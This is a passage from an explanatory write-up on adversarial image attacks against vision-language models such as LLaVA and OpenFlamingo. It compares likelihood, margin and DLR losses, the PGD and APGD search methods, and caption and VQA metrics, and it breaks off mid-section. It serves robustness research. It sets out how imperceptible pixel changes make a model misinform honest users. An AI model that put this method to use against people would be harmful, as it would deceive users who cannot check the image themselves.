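# Attacking the likelihood of correct answers in generative multimodal models: how the choice of loss shapes the damage

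## How a multimodal model writes an answer, and how an image attack on it is set up

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes text, such as a caption or the answer to a question. An adversarial attack changes the image, usually by too little for a person to notice, to make that text wrong. The attacker chooses a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Choosing a loss is fairly easy for an image classifier, because it picks one label from a fixed list and every other label is a mistake. The choice is harder for a model that writes free text, because its answers don't come from a fixed list.

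Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, collected many human descriptions of the same photographs, including one of a long-haired cow. One person wrote "A cow is standing in a field" and another "This horned creature is getting his picture taken". Both are correct, but they share only the word "is". An attack that moved a model from the first caption to the second would change nearly every word and leave the caption correct, whereas changing only "cow" to "car" would make it wrong. So it isn't obvious how an attacker's loss should define "wrong", and the answer depends a good deal on how the model produces text.

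### From pixels to words

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), splits a multimodal model's computation into encoding, fusion and generation. During encoding, the vision encoder turns the image into feature vectors. Many open models use CLIP as the encoder. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs to place matching images and texts close together in one vector space.

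Models differ more in the fusion step. In LLaVA, an open model used in much of the robustness literature, a projection layer converts image features into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. OpenFlamingo, an open-source implementation of Flamingo, adds cross-attention layers inside the language model that let each text position draw on the image features. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers generally freeze the vision encoder while training the connection between it and the language model. Several different models therefore contain the same unchanged CLIP network and share its weaknesses.

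Generation happens one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and a standard function (the softmax) turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole text $y$ given an image $x$ is then a product, which Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, write as

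$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Here $y_l$ is the token at position $l$, and $y_{<l}$ is all the tokens before it. The probabilities are also conditioned on the prompt, which the formula omits for brevity. The last token is normally a special marker that ends the text.

### Scoring a given caption and writing a new one

Suppose a model gives the six words of the caption "a cow stands in a field" probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5. These numbers are invented, and the example treats each word as one token and ignores the end marker. The caption's probability is their product, about 0.045. Even without an attack, this good caption has a probability under 5%, because most of the remaining probability belongs to other good captions.

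Each of those six numbers is computed with the caption's own earlier words as context. The 0.7 for "in" is the probability of "in" after "a cow stands", even if the model would not have written "stands" itself. Scoring a given text this way is called teacher forcing, a method that comes from training. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) traces it to Williams and Zipser in 1989 and describes it as supplying the correct prefix while the network learns to predict the next word.

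In ordinary use there is no correct prefix to supply, so the model continues from what it has already written. This is called free-running generation. In its simplest form, greedy decoding, the model repeatedly appends the most probable next token until it produces the end marker. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) lists two alternatives: drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and beam search, which keeps a few candidate texts at once. None of these methods is sure to find the most probable caption overall, because there are far too many possible texts to search.

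The two modes can differ even on a clean image. If "is" has probability 0.4 at the third position and "stands" has 0.3, greedy decoding writes "a cow is" and probably continues with "standing in a field", while teacher forcing continues from "a cow stands". Suppose an attacker then changes the image just enough to make "dog" more likely than "cow" at the second position. The free-running model writes "a dog" and generates the rest of the sentence from there. Teacher forcing still supplies "a cow" as context at the third position, so the attack lowers the factor for "cow" in the score but may hardly change the later factors.

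Bengio and colleagues described the same mismatch as a training problem. They warned that an early mistake is fed back into the model as input and can put it in a state it never encountered in training, after which errors accumulate. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) tried to remove the difference by training the network to have similar internal dynamics during training and generation. Both groups worked with recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers in current vision-language models. In the product formula, each token's probability still depends on the earlier tokens, but only experiments can show how much one wrong word affects the rest of a modern model's answer.

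Attackers score by teacher forcing because one pass through the model gives the probability of every token in the reference answer (a caption or answer that the dataset counts as correct), and those probabilities change smoothly as the pixels change. Greedy output stays the same until a different token becomes the most probable, then changes abruptly, so it gives the attacker no gradient to follow. The drawback of teacher forcing is that the attacker optimises along a sequence of words that the model may not generate.

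### Who attacks whom, and how much of the image may change

In the standard white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public. For closed models, *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach as crafting the image on vision encoders the attacker does have and relying on the effect carrying over to the closed model.

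The main victim of this kind of attack is an honest user. Schlarmann and Hein contrast this with jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker and wants forbidden output. In the case they study, a third party puts a manipulated picture online, someone else asks a model about it, and the model misinforms that person. The picture looks normal and the model is usually right, so the user has little reason to doubt the answer. Some users could not check the answer against the picture themselves. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) names help for visually impaired people as a use for systems that answer questions about images.

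To keep the user from noticing the attack, the attacker works within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Pixel values are usually scaled from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour channel, so a budget of 1/255 allows a change of one level up or down, and 4/255 allows up to four. The budget bounds the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change, so all the values may change at once, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them. Schlarmann and Hein use 1/255 and 4/255 and call such changes hardly visible, especially at 1/255. Jailbreak studies have often allowed 16/255 or more, which makes sense when only the attacker sees the image.

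### Climbing the loss

The basic search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool for testing classifiers. The name speaks of descent because optimisers conventionally minimise; an attacker who wants a high loss goes uphill. One iteration is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t})\right)\right)$$

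The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the image, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, suppose a pixel value started at 100, the budget is four levels, and the value is now 103. A step of two levels would raise it to 105, and the projection would bring it back to 104.

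The awkward part is the step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, complained that results depend heavily on it, that with a fixed step the loss soon stops rising however many iterations follow, and that PGD has no way to react when progress stalls. Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, sets the step size as it goes:

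1. Begin with a step of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed range.
2. Compute a gradient step and project it, as in PGD. Then move by three quarters of that step plus one quarter of the previous iteration's move, and project again.
3. Keep a copy of the image with the highest loss so far.
4. At set checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step. Halve it if fewer than three quarters of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it also if the last checkpoint left the step alone and the best loss hasn't improved since.
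5. After halving, restart from the saved best image.

The checkpoints get closer together as the run goes on. With 100 iterations, they fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search explores widely at first and refines later. The only parameter left to choose is the number of iterations. For OpenFlamingo, Schlarmann and Hein changed only the first step, from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, because they found that this strengthened the attack.

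Published results conflict on whether APGD is a stronger search than PGD with a fixed step. Croce and Hein reported that, on the usual classifier loss, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 defended classifiers. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that APGD often does no better than fixed-step PGD, and sometimes does worse. Both comparisons used classifiers, so neither establishes which method is stronger against models that write text. An attacker can use either method to increase any chosen loss, so a comparison between two losses is fair only if both get the same search method, budget and number of iterations.

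### Any wrong answer, or one particular answer

In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the output to be wrong. Attacks on vision-language models usually do this by raising the negative log-probability of a reference answer, summed over its tokens. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) point out in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that developers minimise this same sum when they train the model. The attacker increases it instead, by changing the image's pixels rather than the model's weights. Another loss, borrowed from attacks on classifiers, uses the gap between the correct token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens.

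In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a text and lowers the same sum for that text until the model writes it. Success is easy to define because the text either appears in the output or doesn't. An untargeted attack has no such test, because its loss pushes the model away from one wording without specifying a replacement. The model may call the cow a car, or merely a horned creature.

### Measuring the damage

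For captions, most studies report CIDEr, the score that Vedantam and colleagues designed to measure how closely a sentence matches what people in general say about an image. It counts sequences of one to four words. Each sequence gets more weight the more often it occurs in the sentence and less weight the more images in the dataset have it in their human captions, so "in a" counts for little and "long hair" for more. For each sequence length $n$ the weights form a vector $g^n$, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the vector of the candidate caption $c$ and those of the $m$ human captions $s_j$:

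$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

The final score is the average of the scores for the four phrase lengths. A variant called CIDEr-D also penalises captions that differ in length from the human-written ones and gives no extra credit for repeating a phrase.

In 2023 Schlarmann and Hein gave 155.1 as the best CIDEr score of any model on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with several human captions each. They also randomly shuffled 1,000 human captions from COCO a hundred times and got an average score of 3.01, so a score near 3 is about what a caption gets when it is paired with the wrong picture. CIDEr can also give a true caption a low score. The "horned creature" caption for the cow photograph, for example, would score badly because it shares few phrases with the others.

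Short answers to questions need a different measure. For VQA accuracy, Agrawal and colleagues collected ten human answers per question and gave a reply full credit if at least three people had given exactly that answer:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\; 1\right)$$

If two of the ten said "tan", the reply "tan" earns two thirds. This allows for questions with several acceptable answers, such as "white", "tan" and "off-white". Before comparing answers, the scorer lowercases them, writes numbers as digits and removes articles and punctuation. The match must then be exact, so a model that starts answering in full sentences loses credit even when it is correct. Agrawal and colleagues decided against softer similarity measures because these tend to group words like "left" and "right" together.

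More recent work often uses a language model as a judge to compare captions. The judge reads two captions and scores their similarity from 0 to 1, and a cut-off on that score determines whether the attack succeeded. A targeted attack like that of Shahgir and colleagues succeeds if the caption of the attacked image is similar enough to the caption of the target image, while an untargeted attack only has to make the caption differ enough from the original. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge to give 0.5 to 0.7 to texts with the same subject but missing details, and 0.3 to 0.5 to texts that share only a general theme. Unlike CIDEr, a judge of this kind can count a horned creature as a possible match for a cow. But the success rate depends on the judge, its instructions and the cut-off, so two studies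 that differ in any of these may report different rates for the same attack.

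## Likelihood loss and margin loss at a single word

Choosing the next token is a classification problem, with the vocabulary as the labels. An attacker can therefore apply any loss that works on classifiers to a single word.

Suppose a captioning model has written "a" and the next word in the reference caption is "dog". To keep the arithmetic short, assume the vocabulary has only four tokens, with logits on the clean image of 4 for "dog", 3 for "puppy", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "car". The softmax turns these invented logits into probabilities of 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01, so the model writes "dog".

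### The likelihood loss as a divergence

Write $z_k$ for the logit of token $k$, $p_k$ for its probability and $y$ for the correct token. The likelihood loss at one position is

$$L(z,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

with a natural logarithm. It is 0 when the model is certain of the correct token, and 0.36 in the example. Work on classifiers usually calls the same quantity cross-entropy.

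Raising this loss also maximises a divergence, in a fairly narrow sense. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $p$ lies from a reference distribution $q$:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Let $q$ be the one-hot distribution for the correct answer, which puts probability 1 on "dog" and 0 on every other token. Tokens with $q_k = 0$ contribute nothing to the sum, leaving only $\log(1/p_y)$, which is the likelihood loss. If $p$ and $q$ were swapped, the divergence would be infinite whenever the model gave any probability to a wrong token.

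So the attack drives the model away from a label, and driving it away from its own prediction on the clean image would require a different divergence. Since only one term remains, the loss depends only on the probability of "dog". If an attack cuts that probability to 0.08, the loss is 2.53 whether the other 0.92 goes to "puppy", goes to "car", or is split equally among all three rivals.

### Why classifier attacks moved to the logits

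The margin loss came out of an attempt to break defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) examined in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. This defence trains a network with its logits divided by a constant $T$, then removes the division when the network is used, so the logits come out roughly $T$ times too large. With $T = 100$, the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. The softmax then gives the top label a probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and attacks that follow this gradient make no progress. The defence had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But the scaling alone gives no protection, because multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest.

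Carlini and Wagner skipped the softmax and worked with the logits directly. In a targeted attack with target label $t$, their attacker minimises

$$f = \max\left(\max_{k\neq t} z_k - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner difference is the distance by which the target trails its strongest rival. The constant $\kappa$, zero or more, sets the lead at which the loss stops falling. With this loss they found adversarial images for every distilled network and every image they tried. An untargeted attack turns the formula round and maximises

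$$M(z,y) = \min\left(\max_{k\neq y} z_k - z_y,\; \kappa\right)$$

In the example, the gap is $3 - 4 = -1$. It turns positive when another token overtakes "dog", and the clamp $\kappa$ limits how much further the loss can rise. Some later attacks omit the clamp, so the gap can grow without limit.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate losses, including the hinge, and called cross-entropy the worst, although it did not have the lowest success rate. On handwritten digits, cross-entropy succeeded on every image, while three losses built on probabilities failed on about half of the images in some settings. But it needed larger changes than the hinge, with an average Euclidean distance of 4.35 against 3.47 for randomly chosen targets. Their explanation is specific to their search, which minimised the size of the change plus a constant times the loss. The cross-entropy gradient was about $2^{-20}$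 near the original image and $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial one, so no single constant could balance the two terms throughout. PGD with a fixed perturbation budget has no such constant, so this objection to the likelihood loss doesn't apply to it.

Croce and Hein found a remaining weakness in the margin loss. Its value still changes when a network multiplies all its logits by a constant, so a defence with an extreme scale could in principle still hide the gradient. Their difference of logits ratio, or DLR, divides the gap by another gap:

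$$\mathrm{DLR}(z,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, DLR is $-1/3$. Multiplying all four logits by 100 leaves DLR unchanged, but lowers the margin to $-100$ and the likelihood loss to practically zero. While the correct token has the largest logit, DLR stays between $-1$ and 0, and the denominator favours images on which the second-largest logit rises to match the largest while the third stays lower.

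With only two classes there is no third logit, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks networks that separate marked from unmarked ballots, keeps only the numerator, which is the margin loss. Language models don't have this problem because their vocabularies are far larger.

Replacing cross-entropy with a margin-based loss usually made attacks on classifiers stronger. Croce and Hein's APGD reduced the average accuracy of 43 defended classifiers to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng et al., 2024) compared losses using PGD on 29 classifiers from the top of a public robustness leaderboard. The margin loss beat cross-entropy on 26 of them, once by almost eight percentage points, but cross-entropy was slightly ahead on three ImageNet models.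 Both comparisons count any changed label as a complete success, however close in meaning the new label is to the old one.

### Which logits each loss pushes

The derivative of $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$ with respect to $z_k$ is just $p_k$, and the term $-z_y$ adds $-1$ for the correct token. The gradient of the likelihood loss is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k = y\\ p_k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

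On the clean image this gives $-0.30$ for "dog", $+0.26$ for "puppy", $+0.03$ for "cat" and $+0.01$ for "car". The entries sum to zero, so the total upward push on the rivals equals the downward push on "dog", and "puppy" receives 84% of that upward push. The loss has the same value however the lost probability is divided among the rivals, but its slope depends on that division because the softmax weights each rival by the probability it already has.

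The margin loss has a gradient of $-1$ for "dog", $+1$ for "puppy" and 0 for "cat" and "car". Dividing the likelihood gradient by 0.30 puts it on the same scale, with values of $-1$, $+0.84$, $+0.11$ and $+0.04$. At the start of an attack, the two losses therefore differ in only a sixth of the upward push, which the likelihood loss gives to "cat" and "car" and the margin loss gives to "puppy".

They are in fact close relatives. *MMA Training* (2018), a method for training classifiers so that inputs lie far from the decision boundary, ran into trouble with the margin loss because its gradient jumps whenever a different rival becomes the strongest. The remedy was to replace the maximum with a smooth version:

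$$S(z,y) = \log\sum_{k\neq y} e^{z_k} - z_y$$

The likelihood loss $L$ and this soft margin $S$ are related by $L = \log(1 + e^{S})$, so their gradients are proportional and any change to the image that raises one raises the other. The soft margin exceeds the ordinary gap by at most $\log(K-1)$ for a vocabulary of $K$ tokens. In the example, the soft margin is $-0.83$ and the ordinary gap is $-1$. With 32,000 tokens, the difference could reach 10.4 if all the rivals were tied. The likelihood and margin losses can therefore differ much more when a model spreads its probability over many tokens than when there is one clear runner-up.

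Xie and colleagues point out another identity. The log-sum term is the same in every log-probability, so it cancels from the gap between two logits:

$$\max_{k\neq y} z_k - z_y = -\log p_y + \log p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the strongest rival. An attacker who raises the unclamped margin is thus raising the likelihood loss and, at the same time, gathering probability on a single wrong token. Xie and colleagues think this concentration is why the margin does better on classifiers, since cross-entropy spreads its effort over several directions and may settle on none of them. Their own loss, $p_{\max} - p_y$, weights the two terms by the current probabilities, and they report that it was stronger than cross-entropy, DLR and the margin on all 29 models, by at most 1.56 points over the best of the three.

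All of this concerns logits, and an attacker can only change pixels. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\left(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Each rival contributes its probability times the rate at which the pixels can close its gap to "dog". That rate could matter a lot, because "dog" and "puppy" presumably draw on much the same visual features, so a change that lowers one logit may well lower the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a change to the image would narrow the gap for "puppy" by 0.1 and the gap for "cat" by 2. "Puppy" would then add 0.026 to the likelihood loss and "cat" 0.069, while the margin loss would rise by only 0.1, the change in the gap for "puppy". The 84% share for "puppy" is calculated from the logits alone, so its share of the effect may be different on a real image.

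### Confident models and vanishing gradients

The positive entries of the likelihood loss's gradient in the logits sum to $1 - p_y$. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9999, that sum is 0.0001, while the margin loss's gradient still has entries of $-1$ and $+1$. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that the cross-entropy gradient often has a size of $10^{-5}$ or less when a classifier is confident and can reach 1 when the top two labels are nearly tied. The size of the margin loss's gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten.

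Small cross-entropy gradients misled the developers of one defence. In their evaluation, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the margin loss, at the same budget. The gap arose because their version of PGD neither took the sign of the gradient nor normalised it, so its steps were tiny when the prediction was confident. Standard PGD uses only the sign, so a small gradient does little harm unless it is too small for floating-point arithmetic to represent accurately.

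Croce and Hein found that nearly all entries of the cross-entropy gradient were exactly zero for a defended classifier of small photographs, which made PGD ineffective. When they divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves every decision unchanged, the same attack measured the model's robustness much more accurately. Rounding can also distort the gradient's direction without reducing it to zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst-case truncation error at $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit numbers and $2^{-10}$ for 16-bit ones. This error can outweigh the term that closes the gap between the top two logits when that term is tiny. They keep the cross-entropy but first divide the logits by the current gap between the top two, times a constant chosen to minimise the error, and report stronger attacks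 than with the plain cross-entropy, margin or DLR loss.

Carlini and Wagner had already noticed that dividing a distilled network's logits by $T$ would stop the gradient from vanishing. These results are evidence against computing the likelihood loss on badly scaled logits, but much weaker evidence against the likelihood loss itself.

### No upper limit

As $p_y$ approaches zero, $-\log p_y$ grows without bound. Each halving of the probability adds 0.69 to the loss, so the attacker can always increase it further. But the gradient stays bounded, since the push on "dog" approaches $-1$ and the pushes on its rivals approach a total of $+1$.

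Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, worked out what this means for models that assign a label to every pixel of an image. They proved the following bounds on the length of the gradient in the logits:

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \lVert\nabla_z L\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y)$$

Both bounds rise as $p_y$ falls, so the pixels the model gets most wrong influence the attack most, and those it still labels correctly have less influence. An attacker who wants to flip 100,000 pixels therefore wastes effort on the ones that have already flipped. A caption's loss also sums many such terms, one per token, although a caption has far fewer tokens than an image has pixels.

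A clamped margin doesn't have this problem, because its gradient is zero once the gap reaches $\kappa$. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used that property in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, where they extended both losses to image captioning. In their targeted attacks, a target word that led by the required amount stopped contributing to the loss, so the optimiser could work on the other words. They found similar results with the likelihood loss. The clamp is easy to justify in a targeted attack, where the attacker only needs the target word to rank first, but an untargeted attacker has less reason to stop when "dog" loses its lead.

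### What counts as wrong: "puppy" or "cat"

An attacker might produce any of these three images. In case A, the logits for "dog", "puppy", "cat" and "car" are 3.2, 3.4, 1 and 0. In case B they are 1, 1, 3 and 2, and in case C they are 0, 5, 1 and 0.

| | Output | Probability of "dog" | Likelihood loss | Margin, no clamp | Margin, $\kappa = 0$ | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | dog | 0.70 | 0.36 | −1 | −1 | −0.33 |
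| Case A | puppy | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Case B | cat | 0.08 | 2.49 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Case C | puppy | 0.007 | 5.03 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

With $\kappa = 0$, the clamped margin loss gives an attacker in case A no reason to continue. "Puppy" is already more likely than "dog", so the gradient is zero, and moving to case B or C would not improve the loss. On a classifier benchmark this counts as a full success, but in a caption, replacing "dog" with "puppy" may not misinform the user at all.

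The likelihood loss still has a slope in case A, with $-0.58$ for "dog", $+0.51$ for "puppy", and the rest split between "cat" and "car". "Puppy" now accounts for 89% of the total positive slope, up from 84%. If the attacker could move the logits freely, this share would keep growing as the loss increased, leading towards case C, where the model gives "puppy" a probability of 97%. The loss there is twice as high as in case B, but the caption is no more wrong than in case A. At a single word, the likelihood loss and the clamped margin mainly differ in where they stop. They start in nearly the same direction, and going further doesn't by itself produce a worse word. Without the clamp, the margin doesn't stop either, and it ranks the three cases in the same order as the likelihood loss.

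A higher likelihood loss doesn't guarantee that the word has changed. With logits of 3, 2.9, 2.9 and 2.9, the model still writes "dog", yet the loss is 1.31, well above the loss in case A. A loss below $\log 2$, or 0.69, means that the correct token has more than half the probability, so it is still the most likely. For a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, a loss above $\log K$ means that some other token is more likely than the correct one. Between these two limits, either is possible, and for 32,000 tokens the upper limit is 10.4.

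*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a small classifier for which the permitted change with the highest cross-entropy leaves the label correct, while a search based on the margin finds a change that makes it wrong. The margin's sign shows whether the top token has changed, but its size is less informative. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a loss can always rank classifiers by their true error rate under attack only if, for each label, it has one value for all correct predictions and a higher value for all wrong ones, with the same gap between the two values for every label. Cross-entropy, the margin and DLR all vary among correct predictions, so each can rank two models in the wrong order.

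These losses treat all wrong tokens as interchangeable, whatever they mean. Swapping the logits of "puppy" and "cat" in case B would make the model write "puppy" instead, but every number in that row of the table would stay the same. If attacks on the likelihood do turn dogs into cats more often than into puppies, the cause must be how changes to the image move the logits jointly, or what happens over the rest of the sentence.

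## From one word to a whole answer: does lowering likelihood disrupt more?

A caption has many words, so an attacker who has chosen a loss for one word must also decide how to combine the losses for all of them. Depending on that choice, the attack may need to change only one word or every word. Some margin losses can be satisfied by changing one word, but others can't. The argument that the likelihood loss is better because it damages the whole answer therefore applies only against the first kind.

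### Four losses for a sequence

Take a reference answer $y$ with tokens $y_1$ to $y_L$, scored by teacher forcing. The summed likelihood loss is

$$L_{\text{seq}}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Schlarmann and Hein raise this sum in their untargeted attacks on OpenFlamingo, and Malik and colleagues do the same with LLaVA.

For the margin versions, let $g_t$ be the gap at position $t$, meaning the highest logit among the other tokens minus the logit of $y_t$. One option is to clamp each gap and add them up:

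$$M_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\min(g_t, \kappa)$$

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) uses this loss against models that translate or summarise text, with the sign reversed because it minimises the loss. The attack changes words in the input instead of pixels. The sum reaches its maximum only when every position has flipped by at least $\kappa$.

Another option needs only one position to flip:

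$$M_{\text{any}}(x) = \min\left(\max_t g_t,\; \kappa\right)$$

This any-position margin is the closest counterpart to the classifier's loss. Greedy decoding reproduces the reference if and only if each reference token is the model's top choice given the tokens before it. So, ties aside, the greedy output differs from the reference if and only if at least one gap is positive. Teacher forcing adds no error, because the model's output matches the reference until the first changed token.

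The last option compares whole sentences:

$$M_{\text{sent}}(x) = \max_{y' \neq y}\log p(y' \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

No attacker can compute this exactly, because the maximum runs over every other text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{27}$ texts of six tokens alone. Beam search could find a highly likely alternative, but it would usually be a paraphrase. For a photograph of a stop sign, the three captions that Chen and colleagues' model ranked highest included "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road" and the same sentence with "street" in place of "road". For a tennis photograph, all three captions described a man holding a racquet on a court. An attack that only raised the second-ranked text above the first could leave the user with an equally good description.

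Chen and colleagues began with a condition of this kind, requiring their target caption to be more probable than every other caption. They then replaced it with the requirement that each target word have the highest logit at its position. Meeting this requirement makes greedy decoding produce the target caption, but another caption may still have a higher total probability.

### The argument in four premises

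The argument that the likelihood loss disrupts generated text more broadly runs as follows:

1. Class labels exclude each other, but correct answers do not.
2. Crossing one margin may change only a harmless word.
3. The likelihood loss keeps pushing at every position after the first word has flipped.
4. Every position reads the same perturbed image features.

Therefore, an attack on the likelihood spreads its damage through the answer, while an attack on a margin may stop at a paraphrase.

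Likelihood attacks often produce captions unrelated to the picture, such as a giraffe drinking from a bucket when the picture shows a herd of horses. This fits the conclusion, but margin attacks might do the same, so the premises need checking one at a time.

### Correct answers overlap

More than one caption can be correct for the same image, as the two descriptions of the cow showed. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses a model to judge attacks on captions, because no label marks a caption as correct or incorrect.

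Chen and colleagues give a rough measure of how much correct captions can vary. They ran two captioning models, Show-and-Tell and Show-Attend-and-Tell, on the same unaltered photographs. Both models were trained on the same dataset and used the same encoder design. They compared the two models' captions using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many word sequences of one text also occur in another. The captions scored about 0.65 for single words and 0.35 for sequences of up to four words. Some of the captions were surely wrong, but others differed only in wording. For one picture, the first model wrote of a woman riding a bike with a dog on it, and the second of a woman sitting on a bicycle with a dog.

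Short answers, by contrast, work much like class labels because they exclude each other, as "two" and "three" do in answer to "How many dogs are there?" If the answer is also a single token, the summed likelihood loss reduces to the single-word loss, and $M_{\text{sum}}$ and $M_{\text{any}}$ are the same. The argument therefore applies mostly to captions and longer answers.

Even for captions, the likelihood loss has another drawback, because correct answers overlap and making one improbable leaves the others available. In the earlier invented example, "a cow stands in a field", the model gives "stands" a probability of 0.3 and "is" 0.4 after "a cow". If an attack lowers "stands" to 0.03 and the lost probability goes to the other tokens in proportion, the loss rises by 2.30, but the probability of "is" rises to 0.55. The model is then more likely than before to write "a cow is standing in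 a field", which is also correct.

Suppose the attack instead halves the probability of "cow" from 0.6 to 0.3. This adds only 0.69 to the loss, but it halves the probability of every caption that begins with "a cow". If both changes were equally easy to make, the likelihood loss would favour the harmless one. But the harmless change is probably harder to make, because the choice between "stands" and "is" hardly depends on the picture, so changing pixels may have little effect on it.

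Paraphrases seem to protect an undefended model very little. Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA with a budget of 8/255, using one reference caption per COCO image, and the model's CIDEr score fell from 121.30 to 6.34. CIDEr compares the output with all the human captions for an image, so the score would have stayed much higher if the model had switched to another good caption. A stronger attack that used several reference captions reduced the score to 1.63.

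The difference was much larger for LLaVA with FARE, a version of CLIP trained to resist attacks. The model scored 48.55 when the attack used one reference and 17.91 under the stronger attack. Surviving paraphrases could explain part of that difference, but the stronger attack also used higher numerical precision on the images that had resisted earlier attempts. In a test on 200 samples from each of two datasets, Schlarmann and colleagues found an ensemble of attacks "decisively stronger" than the single attack from 2023. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra references either.

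### One changed word

Cheng and colleagues considered it trivial for their method to change the output somewhere, and noted that the changed word might be "the" or "a". They instead wanted an output that shared no words with the original.

Their loss doesn't quite enforce this, because it only encourages a different token at each position. Suppose the model used to write "a cow is standing in a field" and now writes "a brown cow is standing in a field". The extra word shifts everything after it, so every token from the second position onwards is different, even though the meaning and nearly all the words are the same.

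With the any-position margin, the word with the smallest lead tends to flip first. In the invented example, "is" leads "stands" by $\log(0.4/0.3)$, or 0.29 logits, a much smaller lead than the noun for a clearly visible object would have. The attack would then stop at "a cow stands", having changed nothing that matters. This is consistent with *Few Tokens Matter*, in which He, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that attacks flip the top token most often where the model's probabilities were already widely spread.

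The any-position margin loss makes sense only when the reference is the model's own clean caption. If the attacker instead uses the human caption "a cow stands in a field", the gap at the third position is already $+0.29$ on the clean image, because the model scores "is" higher than "stands". The any-position margin is then positive before the attacker changes the image, so with $\kappa = 0$ the loss has no gradient and the attack never starts.

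Changing a small word can still matter, because the model continues from whatever it has written. If "a" becomes "two", the noun must change as well, and if it becomes "an", the next word can no longer be "cow". So a harmless-looking flip may lead to a harmful one, though the any-position margin does not favour flips that do this.

The premise about harmless words holds for the any-position margin and the margin between whole sentences. It is a much weaker objection to the clamped sum, because the sum keeps rising until every position has flipped.

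### What each loss does after the first flip

Consider a caption of six tokens, each with probability 0.9. The summed likelihood loss is $-6\log 0.9 = 0.63$. An attacker might damage this caption in two ways:

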